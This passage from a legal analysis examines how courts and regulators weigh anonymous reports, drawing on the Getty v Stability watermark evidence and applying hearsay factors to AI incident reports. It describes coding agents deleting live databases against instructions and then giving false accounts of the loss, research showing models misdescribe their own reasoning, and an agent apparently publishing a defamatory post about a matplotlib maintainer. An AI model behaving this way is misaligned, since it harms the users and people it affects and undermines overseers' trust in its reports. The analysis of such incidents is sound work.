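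The other gaps were harder to fill. Getty gave the court a table suggesting which version had probably made each unattributed image, but its barrister accepted in closing that few of these inferences could really be drawn. An image from "v1.x or v1.5" could not prove anything about v1.x, because it might have come from v1.5, which was not in the case. An image from either v1.x or v2.x was also not enough, because the two had different training data and Getty needed separate proof for each.

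In a message to Getty dated 28 August 2022, another American user complained about "AI systems like Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney" and attached a watermarked picture of a group of women. Any of the three products could have made the picture, and Stability was responsible for only one. The date did not help identify which product made it, although the message arrived only a day after the "vector art" post on Reddit.

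Some reports turned out to be about other companies' services. In March 2023 a user in Latin America sent Getty a prompt and a watermarked image. This was more detail than most people gave, but the image came from a website called Stable Diffusion Online, which seemed to have no connection with Stability. A Reddit user who complained of strikingly accurate watermarks later mentioned using Playground, another unconnected platform. Someone else in that thread said they had made a "ridiculous amount of images" and had never seen anything close. Smith thought the thread did little to help answer the threshold question.

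Smith gave no weight to a Reddit post from about August 2024, which was weaker evidence still. The user asked how to remove a blurry watermark from the corner of a picture, but did not mention Getty or iStock and attached no image.

The only image in the annex that Getty attributed to SD XL had the best-documented origin. Stability's own staff had shared it in an internal chat on 4 March 2023, before the first public version of SD XL appeared on 13 April. It showed a musician with steam-powered instruments and had a Getty watermark. Smith found that the image came from a model still in development, while staff were removing watermarked pictures from the training data, and that it therefore could not show what the released version did.

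Smith did not suggest that any of these users had lied or faked an image. Their posts left out information about the product, which users who gave their full names and addresses could also have left out.

### The names Getty withheld

The messages to Getty drew criticism because Getty had blacked out the senders' names and contact details, had not called any of them as witnesses, and had not let Stability see the details so that it could decide whether to call them itself. The High Court of Justice accepted that the messages showed real people generating watermarks. Smith held that the redactions otherwise limited the messages' usefulness because it was "impossible to resolve any ambiguities", and that she had to do her best with the documents alone.

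The August 2022 message shows how this hurt Getty. Its sender could perhaps have said in one line which of the three products had made the picture. Only Getty was in a position to ask, and the image remained useless to it. Because of the redactions, Stability also could not call the senders itself under section 3 of the Civil Evidence Act.

Smith did not make the same criticism of the Reddit evidence, where neither side had the authors' names to disclose. Despite her criticism of the redactions, she named the October 2022 message, which included iStock images, among the evidence she found "particularly persuasive" on v1.x. Its meaning was clear and its date identified the model, so the missing name did little to weaken it.

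### Getty's experiments

Getty had also tried to produce watermarks itself. Farid worked with Emma Varty, a solicitor at Getty's law firm, to enter prompts into seven versions of the model. Some prompts were captions copied from Getty's websites, and others were captions reworded by ChatGPT. Varty invented the rest. Several imitated Getty's captions, and some used the phrases "news photo" or "vector art", which she understood might produce a watermark.

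All five versions from v1.2 to v2.1 produced Getty Images watermarks, and v1.2, v1.3 and v1.4 also produced iStock watermarks when the prompt included "vector art". SD XL and v1.6 produced no watermarks in 2,600 attempts. Separate tests for Getty's copyright claim produced one watermarked image from SD XL and three from v1.6, but the prompts were Getty captions, a reworded caption and one that included the words "Getty Images".

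Brox called the experiments valid as "a proof of existence", meaning they showed that some prompts could produce a watermark. Both experts agreed that the experiments did not show how likely a watermark was in ordinary use. Varty accepted that she was only interested in getting watermarks, and that she would have kept using a prompt that produced ugly or absurd pictures as long as they had watermarks.

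Getty therefore had to show that real users typed prompts like hers. It largely failed to show this for copied captions. Farid's example, from users of the rival generator Midjourney, was not a copied caption. Andrea Gagliano, who runs Getty's AI work, searched 470,000 prompts that customers had typed into Getty's own image generator and found 690 that matched Getty captions by five words or more. In cross-examination she accepted a comparison with 10,000 real Stable Diffusion prompts. Getty's generator had about 15 matches per 10,000 prompts, while the Stable Diffusion sample had one, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anybody might write. Smith rejected the copied, reworded and imitated captions as unrepresentative.

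Smith accepted the phrases "vector art" and "news photo", relying on evidence from unidentified users for both. The Reddit user with the factory pictures had typed "vector art" without any lawsuit in mind. For "news photo", Getty had a picture of Donald Trump behind bars that an unknown user had made with v1.5. The picture proved that a real person had used the phrase, though not what any version in the case had produced. Varty's tests supplied a recorded version and a user in the UK, which most of the posts lacked. Smith inferred from the users' examples and the tests that other people in the UK had typed the same phrases and got the same result.

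Stability's own tests, by contrast, produced no watermarks. Stability took 1,000 real users' prompts from a public collection and ran them 4,000 times on each of four versions. Smith gave this very little weight. Stability had already conceded that one of the four versions, v1.4, produced watermarks, and Brox said that a million samples would have been better.

The arithmetic supports her. By a common rule of thumb, a test with no hits in 4,000 independent tries is compatible with a true rate as high as three in 4,000, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, DreamStudio's first 170 million images would have included more than 100,000 with watermarks. The real uncertainty was larger, because Stability ran each prompt several times and the collection may have over-represented artists' prompts.

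### What Stability's staff had written

Getty also had Stability's internal messages, because parties to a lawsuit must disclose relevant documents to each other. On 28 July 2022, a few weeks before the public release of v1.x, an engineer named Bill Cusick reported watermarks on architectural pictures "once every 20-25 instances". On 15 September, Hugging Face told Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, about a complaint that prompts containing "vector art" very frequently produced iStock watermarks. The Reddit user with the factory pictures had reported the same thing less than three weeks earlier.

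In February 2023 a DreamStudio user emailed Stability about a Getty watermark and said it was not the first. The support team did not dispute this and replied that watermarks would occasionally appear because some of the training images had included them, which it called an "unfortunate byproduct". Smith noted that DreamStudio could only have been running v1.x and v2.0 at the time.

The September notification passed on somebody else's complaint, so it is better evidence that Stability knew of the problem than that the problem existed. The engineer's message and the support team's reply are stronger evidence that it existed, because Stability's staff knew the product and had no reason to invent a fault in it. The engineer was also writing before anyone had a trial to prepare for, and the support team was answering a routine query. Smith inferred that v1.x had tended to produce watermarks during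 training and that the release had not fixed this, which is what the Reddit users had described.

For SD XL, the internal messages helped Stability. In March 2023, staff complained that one unreleased version put a watermark on every other image, and one of them predicted that users would "immediately" attack the company over it. But staff also discussed removing watermarks from the training data, and the engineer who had complained about every other image had not yet seen a watermark from a newer version. No message sent after the release mentioned the problem, and Smith inferred that the filtering had worked.

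Stephan Auerhahn, a former Stability engineer, might have contradicted that when he agreed in cross-examination that watermarks had been "too prevalent" with SD XL. Getty's barrister showed him only messages from before the release and did not ask whether the problem had continued afterwards, so Smith took him to mean the earlier period. His evidence was ambiguous in much the same way as the redacted messages, even though he was answering questions in court.

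### The findings for each version

| Version | Public release | Getty Images watermark | iStock watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.2, v1.3 and v1.4 | August 2022 | Proved | Proved |
| v2.0 and v2.1 | November and December 2022 | Proved | Not proved |
| SD XL | In stages from April 2023 | Not proved | Not proved |
| v1.6 | About November 2023 | Not proved | Not proved |

The first row applies only to Stability's own online services, because Smith had held that a German research group, not Stability, published the downloadable copies of v1.x. She could not say how many watermarks UK users had seen. The finding on v2.0 has the least support from users, since no image in the annex was identified as coming from that version. It rests more on Varty's "news photo" tests, the support team's email and what people said about version 2 in general.

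Smith found "not one jot of evidence" that a real user in the UK had generated a watermark with SD XL or v1.6. Getty argued that this was unsurprising, because people throw away a spoiled picture and make another without telling anyone. Smith agreed that most users probably do. But users had complained on Reddit within days of the release of v1.x, and she found it striking that nobody seemed to have complained about the later versions. Getty's staff and lawyers had searched Reddit, Twitter and the chat service Discord, and Getty had some 700,000 customers who might have reported a watermark.

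Stability held better evidence, more than 243 million images that DreamStudio users had generated. It said in 2024 that transferring them would take 472 hours, and Getty decided not to pursue them. Smith held that Getty could have analysed or sampled real-life data on a large scale and could not complain about the result, because it had the burden of proof as claimant.

A Reddit post weakens her inference from the lack of complaints about SD XL. On 31 October 2023, a few months after Stability released SD XL for download, a user posted a picture with a badly distorted watermark and wrote that Stable Diffusion had generated it. The post does not identify the version, which could have been SD XL or an older model that the user still had. It therefore cannot count as evidence against SD XL, but it is a reason to be less sure that nobody had complained about that model.

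### The appeals

Getty passed the threshold, but it eventually succeeded only on a narrow set of trade mark issues, according to *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, a summary by the law firm CMS. Those issues concerned iStock watermarks and, for v2.1, Getty Images watermarks.

Stability sought permission to appeal against the trade mark findings, which Smith refused in a ruling of 16 December 2025, also called *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). Stability argued in two of its grounds that the evidence could not support her findings about activity in the UK. She answered that she had reviewed the evidence in detail, including Stability's concessions, and that her findings were "neither wrong nor rationally insupportable".

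Stability also objected to Smith's reading of one of the messages to Getty, on the question of how consumers would understand a watermark, and argued that the message could be interpreted differently. Smith accepted that another judge might have read it differently, but said this was the wrong test. The Court of Appeal had shown similar restraint in *Boyd*.

A party in Stability's position can still ask the Court of Appeal itself for permission to appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty's appeal, which concerns copyright. Smith gave permission for that appeal because it raised a pure question of law, whether an AI model can be an "infringing copy" of the works used to train it. The answer does not depend on what any user reported.

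## Applying the six statutory factors to a single report

In the Getty case, Mrs Justice Smith could compare each Reddit post with expert evidence, test results and the developer's internal messages, but an official who opens the database report has only the post. The section 4 factors suit this stage because the official can apply them with little more than the report and the circumstances in which it arrived. However, a post about an AI system usually combines statements from several people and at least one machine. The official should separate these statements before applying the factors, because they can deserve very different weight.

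### The layers of a report

The person who posted the database report saw a screen, or a picture of one, and perhaps an upset colleague. The colleague must have supplied the rest of the story, namely that there was a live database, that it is gone, and that somebody had told the agent to leave it alone. After the poster's account and the colleague's, the screenshot is a third layer, a record of words that the agent apparently displayed. The agent's claim, in those words, that nothing was lost is a fourth.

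A fault in one layer doesn't necessarily affect the others. If the colleague mistook a test copy for the live database, the complaint is wrong even though the screenshot may be genuine. The colleague may also have lost a real database even if the poster faked the screenshot to make the story more convincing. It helps to write the allegation out as separate sentences and note which person or machine each one came from. In the database report, this shows that the words "against instructions" come only from the colleague, unless the screenshot includes the instructions.

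Nobody is relying on the agent's message for its truth. But if the colleague had then asked the agent what happened, and it had replied that it deleted the tables because it panicked, anyone who quoted that reply to explain the deletion would be relying on the truth of a machine's statement about itself.

### Machine output in English law

English courts have long distinguished between a machine that records an event by itself and one that stores what somebody typed into it. In *The Statue of Liberty* (1968), a case about a ship collision in the Thames, the judge admitted a film of radar echoes that a shore station had made automatically. He treated it as real evidence, meaning something the court can examine for itself, like a photograph. In *R v Spiby* (1990), the Court of Appeal took the same view of records from a hotel computer that logged guests' telephone calls. Such records are not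 hearsay because they do not repeat any person's statement, whereas a stock list typed by a clerk is still the clerk's statement after a computer prints it.

Parliament put this distinction into the Criminal Justice Act 2003. For criminal trials, section 115 limits "statement" to representations made by a person. Under section 129, if a machine's output depends on information a person supplied, whoever relies on the output must prove that the information was accurate.

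The *Civil Evidence Act 1995* has no such provision, and its broad definition of a statement could cover a machine's words. But factor (a) concerns producing "the maker of the original statement as a witness", and nobody can do that with a coding agent. Lawyers could argue either way about whether text from a language model is hearsay. The answer matters less in a civil court than in a criminal one, because a civil court can admit the text in both cases.

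A party relying on machine output also benefits from a presumption. In criminal cases, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that the computer was working properly until Parliament repealed it in 1999. In the following years, the Post Office prosecuted many of the people who ran its branches, using figures from Horizon, an accounting system that turned out to be faulty.

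Members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption in March 2026. Their amendment, set out in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister, who seemed to prefer changing the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the Horizon victims, regretted that this left the presumption in place and asked the minister to follow up through the civil rules.

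The change has since moved slowly. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. Members approved narrower amendments, meant to promote compliance with existing conditions such as those in section 129, but only for consultation with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) lists the proposal under Part 20 of the rules, on hearsay. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, goes from Part 18 to Part 24 without amending Part 20, so the presumption was still in place that summer.

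The presumption that a computer was working is of limited help with reports about AI, because it means only that the computer did what its makers built it to do. A database server is built to log deletions, so an entry in its log is good evidence of a deletion. A language model is built to generate plausible text, and it can work as designed while generating a false statement that no data was lost. The presumption might support the claim that the agent displayed the message, but not that the message is true or that the screenshot is unaltered.

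In a dispute between a user and a developer, the presumption will usually favour the developer, which holds most of the records. Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. An official who doubts a stranger's screenshot but accepts the company's log should at least check whether the log would have captured the event.

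### What a model says about its own motives

Courts tend to believe people who admit something damaging, because few people falsely accuse themselves. A coding agent has no job or reputation to lose, so this reasoning doesn't apply to its confession. The user has often also asked a leading question, such as why the agent deleted the database after being told not to. A model trained to be agreeable may accept everything the question assumes.

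In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, reported that a Replit coding agent had confessed to deleting his live database. The agent said that it had panicked and that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded, so the agent was right about the deletion but wrong that the loss was permanent. Nobody could tell from the message whether "panicked" described anything that had happened inside the model.

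*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gives reasons to doubt models' accounts of their own reasoning. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

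Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined the calculations inside a model directly in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached the correct answer, 95, the model incorrectly described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one.

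There is, however, some evidence that a model's account of itself can have some connection with what goes on inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted concepts in the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials. But an official reading a screenshot cannot tell whether the account in it has any such connection. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the percentages may differ for current agents.

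A confession is worth some attention because the command, file or time it names may be right, and somebody can look for each of them in other records. If the confession is false, it may itself be the misconduct that the user is complaining about. A confession is weakest as an explanation of why the agent acted. Reasoning that the model wrote before the deletion is a somewhat better guide because it was not a reply to an accusation, but the experiment with hints shows that it can also leave out what mattered.

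### What a screenshot, a shared link and a log can prove

A screenshot alone doesn't prove that the conversation it shows took place. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before capturing it, and an image generator can produce a convincing chat window. Even a genuine screenshot shows only one screen of the conversation, usually without the earlier messages or the exact model version.

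A shared link opens a copy of the conversation on the developer's own website, so the reader can be fairly confident that the product generated the text. However, the page may omit standing instructions that the user gave the model, and it does not prove anything about events outside the conversation. For example, a genuine chat can include a message from the model reporting that it deleted a database that never existed.

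A raw log of an agent's session can contain the user's instructions, every command the agent ran, the computer's responses, the times and the model version. If it shows a deletion command followed by a confirmation from the database, the official no longer depends on anybody's description of the deletion. But a log on the user's machine is often a text file that the user can edit. The user would find it much harder to alter a copy held by the developer or a hosting company, though a developer has its own interest in what the copy shows.

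### Factor (a): reaching the author

Factor (a) concerns bringing the maker of a statement to court. For an AI report, the equivalent is whether anyone could have questioned the author and whether they tried, which on most forums takes one private message.

The factor matters most when somebody else passes the report on. If a campaign group forwards the database report and knows how to reach the poster but has not asked them any questions, the official may reasonably wonder why. Smith criticised Getty for something similar when it withheld the names of people who had written to it. If nobody could have traced the poster, their absence has an innocent explanation, and the factor need not reduce the report's weight.

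A reply can add weight to the report, particularly if it includes details unfavourable to the poster. A poster who admits that the colleague had given the agent full administrator rights is more believable than one who insists that the colleague did everything correctly.

### Factor (b): how soon the author wrote

Factor (b) concerns whether a statement was made at the time of the events, when there is less room for forgetting. Timing also matters for AI reports because developers update their products often, so a late report may describe behaviour that no longer occurs, and the relevant logs may be gone. Someone who described an odd failure before the press covered it cannot have copied it from the press, but a post that appears the day after a famous incident may be an imitation.

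The layers can have different dates. The database report went up two days after the event, but the colleague may have taken the screenshot within minutes. The forum's timestamp is itself a machine record, and it shows that the poster had the story by that date.

Prompt reports can also be mistaken, because people who write in the first hour may not have looked for a backup. If Lemkin had written only before he tried to restore his data, his account would have been prompt and sincere but wrong that the loss was permanent. A prompt post that the author later corrects may be better evidence than either version alone.

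### Factor (c): how many hands the story passed through

Factor (c) is whether the evidence involves multiple hearsay, which matters because each person who repeats a story can drop a qualification, such as the word "test" before "database". The official should count separately, for each layer of the report, how many people passed it on. The colleague's account of the deletion reached the forum second-hand. The screenshot may have passed through the same two people without losing a word, because copying a file doesn't change its wording as retelling a story can.

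The original source of a report may be the AI agent itself, because some users learn what an agent did only from its own summary and then repeat that summary as fact. In the database report, the agent denied any loss, so the colleague must have learned of the deletion in some other way, perhaps by opening the database and finding it empty. The official should ask how the colleague found out, because a colleague who looked at the database is a much better source than one who asked the agent again and got a different answer.

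A journalist or the operator of an incident database can also use AI later in the chain to summarise a post. The summary may include details, stated as fact, that no human in the chain supplied.

### Factor (d): motives

Factor (d) covers the motives of "any person involved", which includes the colleague, the poster and anyone who passed the report on. A person may want attention, and stories about AI misbehaviour attract a lot of it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as full of humans pretending to be "powerful or interesting AI behavior". Others may work for a rival company, want a refund or hold a grudge.

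For a deleted database, the most likely motive for a false report is to avoid blame. Somebody at the company has to explain the loss to a manager, and "the agent did it" makes that person look better than "I ran the wrong command". The colleague could have this motive even if the poster has none and believes the story.

A motive to mislead does not show that anyone did. Losing data gives people a real grievance, so an official who discounted every aggrieved user would discount most of the real victims. A motive reduces a report's weight more when it bears on the disputed point. A wish to shift blame gives the colleague little reason to invent the loss itself, but a strong reason to invent an instruction that the agent ignored.

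In *Boyd*, the tenant could at least suggest why his neighbours might lie. Nobody has been able to look into an unidentified poster's motives, so the official can say only that there is no known motive to lie.

### Factor (e): editing, help and purpose

Factor (e) covers editing, collaboration and purpose. A cropped screenshot is an edited account. The cropped part may contain the prompt that made the agent's answer reasonable, or an instruction to play a dishonest assistant. A company that builds a product on someone else's model also usually gives the model its own instructions, which may be hidden from the user, so even a user who shares everything on the screen may not be sharing everything the model received.

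The purpose of a report can increase or reduce its weight. A user who writes a bug report wants the developer to reproduce the fault, and so has a reason to be exact. The Hugging Face user in *Getty* who asked for the watermarks to be trained out was writing for that purpose. Someone who wants a post to go viral has less reason to be exact, because the post only needs to be striking.

Authors now also get help from AI. The Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026) concerned a rape trial in which the complainant was the only prosecution witness. During cross-examination, the defence challenged the complainant about their whereabouts on the night in question. The complainant went home, searched their cloud storage and returned the next day with screenshots. The defence asked for the full contents of the phone, and the download revealed two documents containing a summary of the complainant's account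 and 24 questions with suggested answers. One included a promise to show the complainant "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The complainant said they had used AI to prepare for court. The defence doubted that, but the appeal went ahead on the basis that it was true.

The trial judge stopped the case because he thought a fair trial had become impossible. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in June 2026. It held that no one may coach a witness by any means, including AI, because even an honest witness may shift the emphasis of their evidence to suit what the coach seems to want. But the complainant had texted friends at the time and had given their main account in a recorded police interview, apparently some years before using the AI tool, so the coaching could have affected only the answers in cross-examination. The tool's advice, unlike most private coaching, was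 fully recorded, so a jury could compare those answers with the documents.

An official can use the same approach, although *FGD* was a criminal case and did not concern section 4. If the poster of the database report had a chatbot write it up, the most useful document is whatever the colleague sent the poster on the day, before any AI was involved. The poster's chat with the chatbot, including what the poster typed, is also worth asking for. The judges in *FGD* had the AI tool's output but did not know what the complainant had typed to get it.

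Without earlier drafts, a court may not know whose words it is reading. Doughty Street Chambers' *The dangers of using AI to assist with witness statements* quotes a judge in *Godwin* who could not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied a phrase in the witness statements. The judge had not seen the first drafts, could not be sure that the statements were in the witnesses' own words, and approached their evidence cautiously. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* points out that a court may be unable to tell cosmetic help from real influence afterwards. A court can be cautious for these reasons and still give the evidence some weight. Someone writing in a second language, for example, may use a chatbot only to correct the grammar, which can leave the facts unchanged.

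*FGD* also shows the risk of demanding a complete record. The trial judge ordered the download of the complainant's whole phone partly because her selection of screenshots seemed piecemeal, and the Court of Appeal was concerned about how intrusive the download was. A full log of the coding agent's session could similarly expose customers' records or passwords. A poster who offers the relevant part with names removed, and explains the gaps, has edited the account for a good reason.

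### Factor (f): avoiding scrutiny

Under factor (f), anonymity alone is weak evidence of an attempt to prevent proper evaluation. An employee who exposes a failure at work may lose their job, and Boyd's neighbours had good reason to be afraid of him.

An official should look at how the poster responds when offered a safe way to check the story. If the poster refuses to name the product version, which would identify nobody, fear of the employer does not explain the refusal. If the post disappears after the first technical question, that also gives some cause for suspicion, though a moderator may have removed it or the employer may have ordered the poster to delete it. The report deserves more weight if the poster volunteers a detail that could prove it false, such as the exact time of the incident.

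The official can ask the same about a developer's denial. If a company says its records show no such deletion but will not describe the records it searched, nobody can evaluate that statement either.

### Scoring the database report

| Factor | What the official knows | Effect on weight |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Reaching the author | The account is anonymous, and nobody has yet sent it a message | None yet |
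| (b) Timing | The post came two days after the event; the screenshot may be earlier | Raises it slightly |
| (c) Multiple hearsay | The deletion and the instructions are second-hand; the agent's message is in a picture | Lowers it for the deletion and instructions |
| (d) Motive | The poster's motives are unknown; the colleague may want to shift blame | Lowers it, mainly for the instructions |
| (e) Editing and purpose | There is one screenshot, with no full session and no sign of how the poster wrote the text | Lowers it |
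| (f) Avoiding scrutiny | Nobody has asked for more, so nobody has refused | None yet |

One factor can outweigh the other five, so the right-hand column should not simply be added up. On these facts, an official might reasonably give the post some weight as evidence that the agent displayed the message, less as evidence that the company lost a live database, and little or none as evidence that anyone had forbidden the deletion. Two rows depend on questions nobody has asked yet, so a single reply from the poster could change the assessment.

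### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

An incident from February 2026 shows how different the layers can be. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. On 12 February, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described how a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun had submitted proposal 31132, a small performance improvement, which Shambaugh had closed. The account responded with a link to a blog post attacking him. The post, which 404 Media quotes, accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

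The factors hardly matter in deciding whether the account published an attack on Shambaugh, because the proposal, its closure, the reply and the blog post were all public. Nobody has to trust him to know that the attack existed or what provoked it. He also wrote under his own name, soon after the event, about something that had happened to him.

The public records do not show who, or what, decided to publish the attack on Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh treats the attack as the work of an autonomous agent and calls it a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild". He saw the result, but he could not see whether a person had typed an instruction first. Willison judged that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account was running on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents.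 He relied partly on the crustacean emoji in the account's profile, which fitted OpenClaw's lobster theme. These are sensible inferences, but a person could have produced the same traces. 404 Media wrote more cautiously of an "alleged AI agent".

The blog post also gave the rejection of the code as the reason for the attack. If a model wrote the post, this is a model's account of its own motives and deserves as little weight as any other such account. The sequence of events on GitHub is better evidence that the rejection prompted the post.

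The agent's owner came forward in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the owner called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The Decoder also reports that the owner apologised to Shambaugh and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication.

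The owner did this anonymously. Neither The Decoder nor a published summary of the fourth post on The Shamblog gives a name, so the owner remains an unidentified witness in the coverage from that month. The owner spoke within days and could describe the set-up first-hand, which favours the account under factors (b) and (c). Factor (d) counts against its most important claim, that the agent acted alone, because someone whose agent has just defamed a stranger has a strong reason to say so. The owner's admission of having run the agent is also less convincing because an unnamed person risks little by making it.

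An official could therefore accept that the account published the attack and give some weight to the description of the set-up. The claim that no human asked for the post needs evidence beyond the owner's word. Logs of the agent's instructions could support or contradict it, if someone other than the owner held a copy.

The press coverage added an error. Ars Technica, a technology news site, withdrew its article about the incident because it contained quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Shambaugh was a named witness whom any reporter could have contacted, and his own posts were easy to find online. A reader who relied on the article would have had worse evidence than one who read his blog. The AI Incident Database lists six reports under the incident, but they are not six separate observations of what the agent did, since at least one is a copy of a post by Shambaugh.

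Even if the owner told the truth, a regulator would have trouble deciding which company to question. The owner said the agent had switched between several AI models from different providers, and the blog post does not show which model wrote it.

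## Checking a report whose author cannot be questioned

An official can check much of a report even if its author will never testify. Sending a private message takes minutes, examining a screenshot takes perhaps a day, and running repeat tests takes several days. Getting a company's logs can take weeks of negotiation. It makes sense to do the checks in that order, because a reply to the message may make the later ones easier or unnecessary.

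Companies delete logs on a schedule, so the official should ask the developer on the first day to preserve any that might matter, even if nobody reads them for a month. The request can describe the relevant sessions without mentioning the post, for example all those in which the coding agent ran a command to delete a database in the three days before the post appeared.

### Writing to the poster

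The official can write to the poster through the forum and offer to keep their name from the developer if they give it to the regulator. The poster would then be an anonymous witness rather than an unidentified one. A poster who prefers to stay unnamed can still answer questions and pass some on to the colleague, who is the better witness. The first question should be open and ask only what happened.

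Employers have long had to deal with informants who will talk only in private. In *Linfood Cash & Carry Ltd v Thomson* (1989), a worker accused two colleagues of stealing books of credit notes, but feared violence if they learned who had accused them. An industrial tribunal held that the employer had dismissed the two colleagues unfairly. The managers believed the informant, but they had no corroboration and had not looked hard enough at his motives. The appeal judges rejected the employer's appeal and set out ten steps for handling such informants. The Employment Appeal Tribunal quoted the steps in full in *Ramsey v Walkers Snack Foods Ltd* (2004), and most of them suit the database report.

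| Guidance in *Linfood* | Use with the database report |
|---|---|
| Write down everything the informant says, and remove identifying details later | Keep the full correspondence, and prepare a separate version for the developer |
| Record the date, time and place, and how well the informant could see | Ask when the deletion happened and whether the colleague looked at the database |
| Record why the informant was there and why small details stuck | Ask how the poster heard the story and got the screenshot |
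| Ask about grudges and other reasons to invent | Ask whether anyone at the company has taken the blame for the loss |
| Look for evidence that confirms or undermines the account | Examine the screenshot, repeat the task and seek the logs |
| Inquire tactfully into the informant's background | Read the account's other posts, without trying to unmask its owner |
| Have the person who decides interview the informant | Let the official who will assess the report ask the questions |
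| Show the accused the statement, edited if necessary | Give the developer enough detail to answer the allegation |
| Put the accused's relevant questions to the informant | Send the developer's questions to the poster before deciding |
| Keep full notes | Save the wording and date of every question and answer |

The checklist comes from employment law, which applies a different legal test. A tribunal asks whether the employer reasonably believed, after a reasonable investigation, that the misconduct happened. An employer can pass this test and still be wrong. Following the ten steps therefore makes an official's inquiry fairer and more thorough, but does not in itself make the poster's account more likely to be true.

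In *Ramsey*, the informants were too frightened for all ten to be followed. In 2001 Walkers was putting cash prizes worth about £6,500 a day into crisp packets at its Peterlee factory, and some of its workers were stealing them. Sixteen people gave statements to Louise Patterson, the one manager they trusted. None of them would meet her inside the factory, and some would speak only by telephone. She left out dates, times and places that might identify them. The managers who decided on the dismissals never interviewed the informants and relied on her opinion that they were honest. The tribunal accepted this after much hesitation, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal found no fault with its approach. A journalist who knows the source of a story about an AI system could take Patterson's role and pass questions between the source and whoever is checking the report.

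The editing meant that the accused could not check whether their accusers had even been on shift. One of the accused, Mr Hamblet, had to remove packets from the line as part of his job, and he suggested that somebody had mistaken this for theft. The manager hearing his case asked Patterson how many of his accusers were packaging technicians, who would know what the job involved. The answer, more than half, helped the manager assess their statements without exposing anybody. An official could similarly ask whether the poster's colleague manages databases for a living or had barely used one before.

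With AI systems, the details most useful for checking a report are often the ones most likely to reveal who wrote it. An outsider learns nothing about the user from a session identifier, the code that a service gives to one conversation or run, but the developer can use it to find the account. The developer may be able to find it almost as easily from the exact minute of the deletion. The official should agree with the poster beforehand which of these details the developer may see.

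An official who has to skip some of the steps should not treat that as a reason to disbelieve the report. In *Tai Tarian v Christie* (2020), according to Mondaq, a housing association dismissed a carpenter after a tenant accused him of making homophobic comments. The tenant asked for anonymity, and the two managers who interviewed her were not the ones who decided to dismiss him. A tribunal found the dismissal unfair, but the association appealed successfully. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Law Cases* explains that the tribunal was entitled to criticise the association for withholding redacted notes of the interviews, but had not explained why it was unreasonable to accept the tenant's account. Under *Linfood*, a tribunal needs "logical and substantial grounds" to hold that an employer could not reasonably have believed a witness.

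### Whether the developer can find out who complained

Before answering any questions, a poster may want to know whether the developer could force the regulator to reveal their name. The High Court case *Hayes v The Liberal Democrats* (2023) concerned Josephine Hayes, a barrister and party member who had published her suspicion that an online campaigner called Monica Andersson was a fake. Several people then complained about Hayes to the party. Its rules required complainants to give the party their names but allowed them, with good cause, to withhold their names from the person accused. Two complainants had withheld theirs, and Hayes asked the court to order the party to identify them.

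A court can make a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires someone who has become mixed up in another person's wrongdoing to disclose information. The applicant must have a good arguable claim against the wrongdoer, the person holding the information must be likely to be able to help, and disclosure must be just and proportionate. Disclosure interferes with the complainant's freedom of expression, which includes the freedom to speak anonymously.

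Mr Justice Johnson upheld an earlier refusal. Hayes had not shown that the complaints to the party had caused her the kind of loss her claims required, or that the complainants had acted with malice. She could also make progress against the people she had already identified before asking for more names. Johnson added that the right to a fair hearing does not include an absolute right to learn who the other side is. Hayes had argued that the complainants must have had no good reason for anonymity, since nobody had offered one, but Johnson rejected this because nobody had asked them.

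The ruling is encouraging for people who report AI misbehaviour, but a developer might have a better case than Hayes. A company that lost a large contract over an invented story could point to financial damage, and the invention might be evidence of malice. The attitude of whoever holds the name can also matter. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers and had also received a complaint about Hayes, did not contest her application, and the court ordered it to disclose what it knew. A regulator can honestly promise not to volunteer a name and to resist an application where it has grounds, but it should not promise that the name will never come out. If the poster can answer the important questions without giving a name, the regulator may do better not to ask for one, because it cannot be forced to disclose a name it does not have.

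### Authenticating the screenshot

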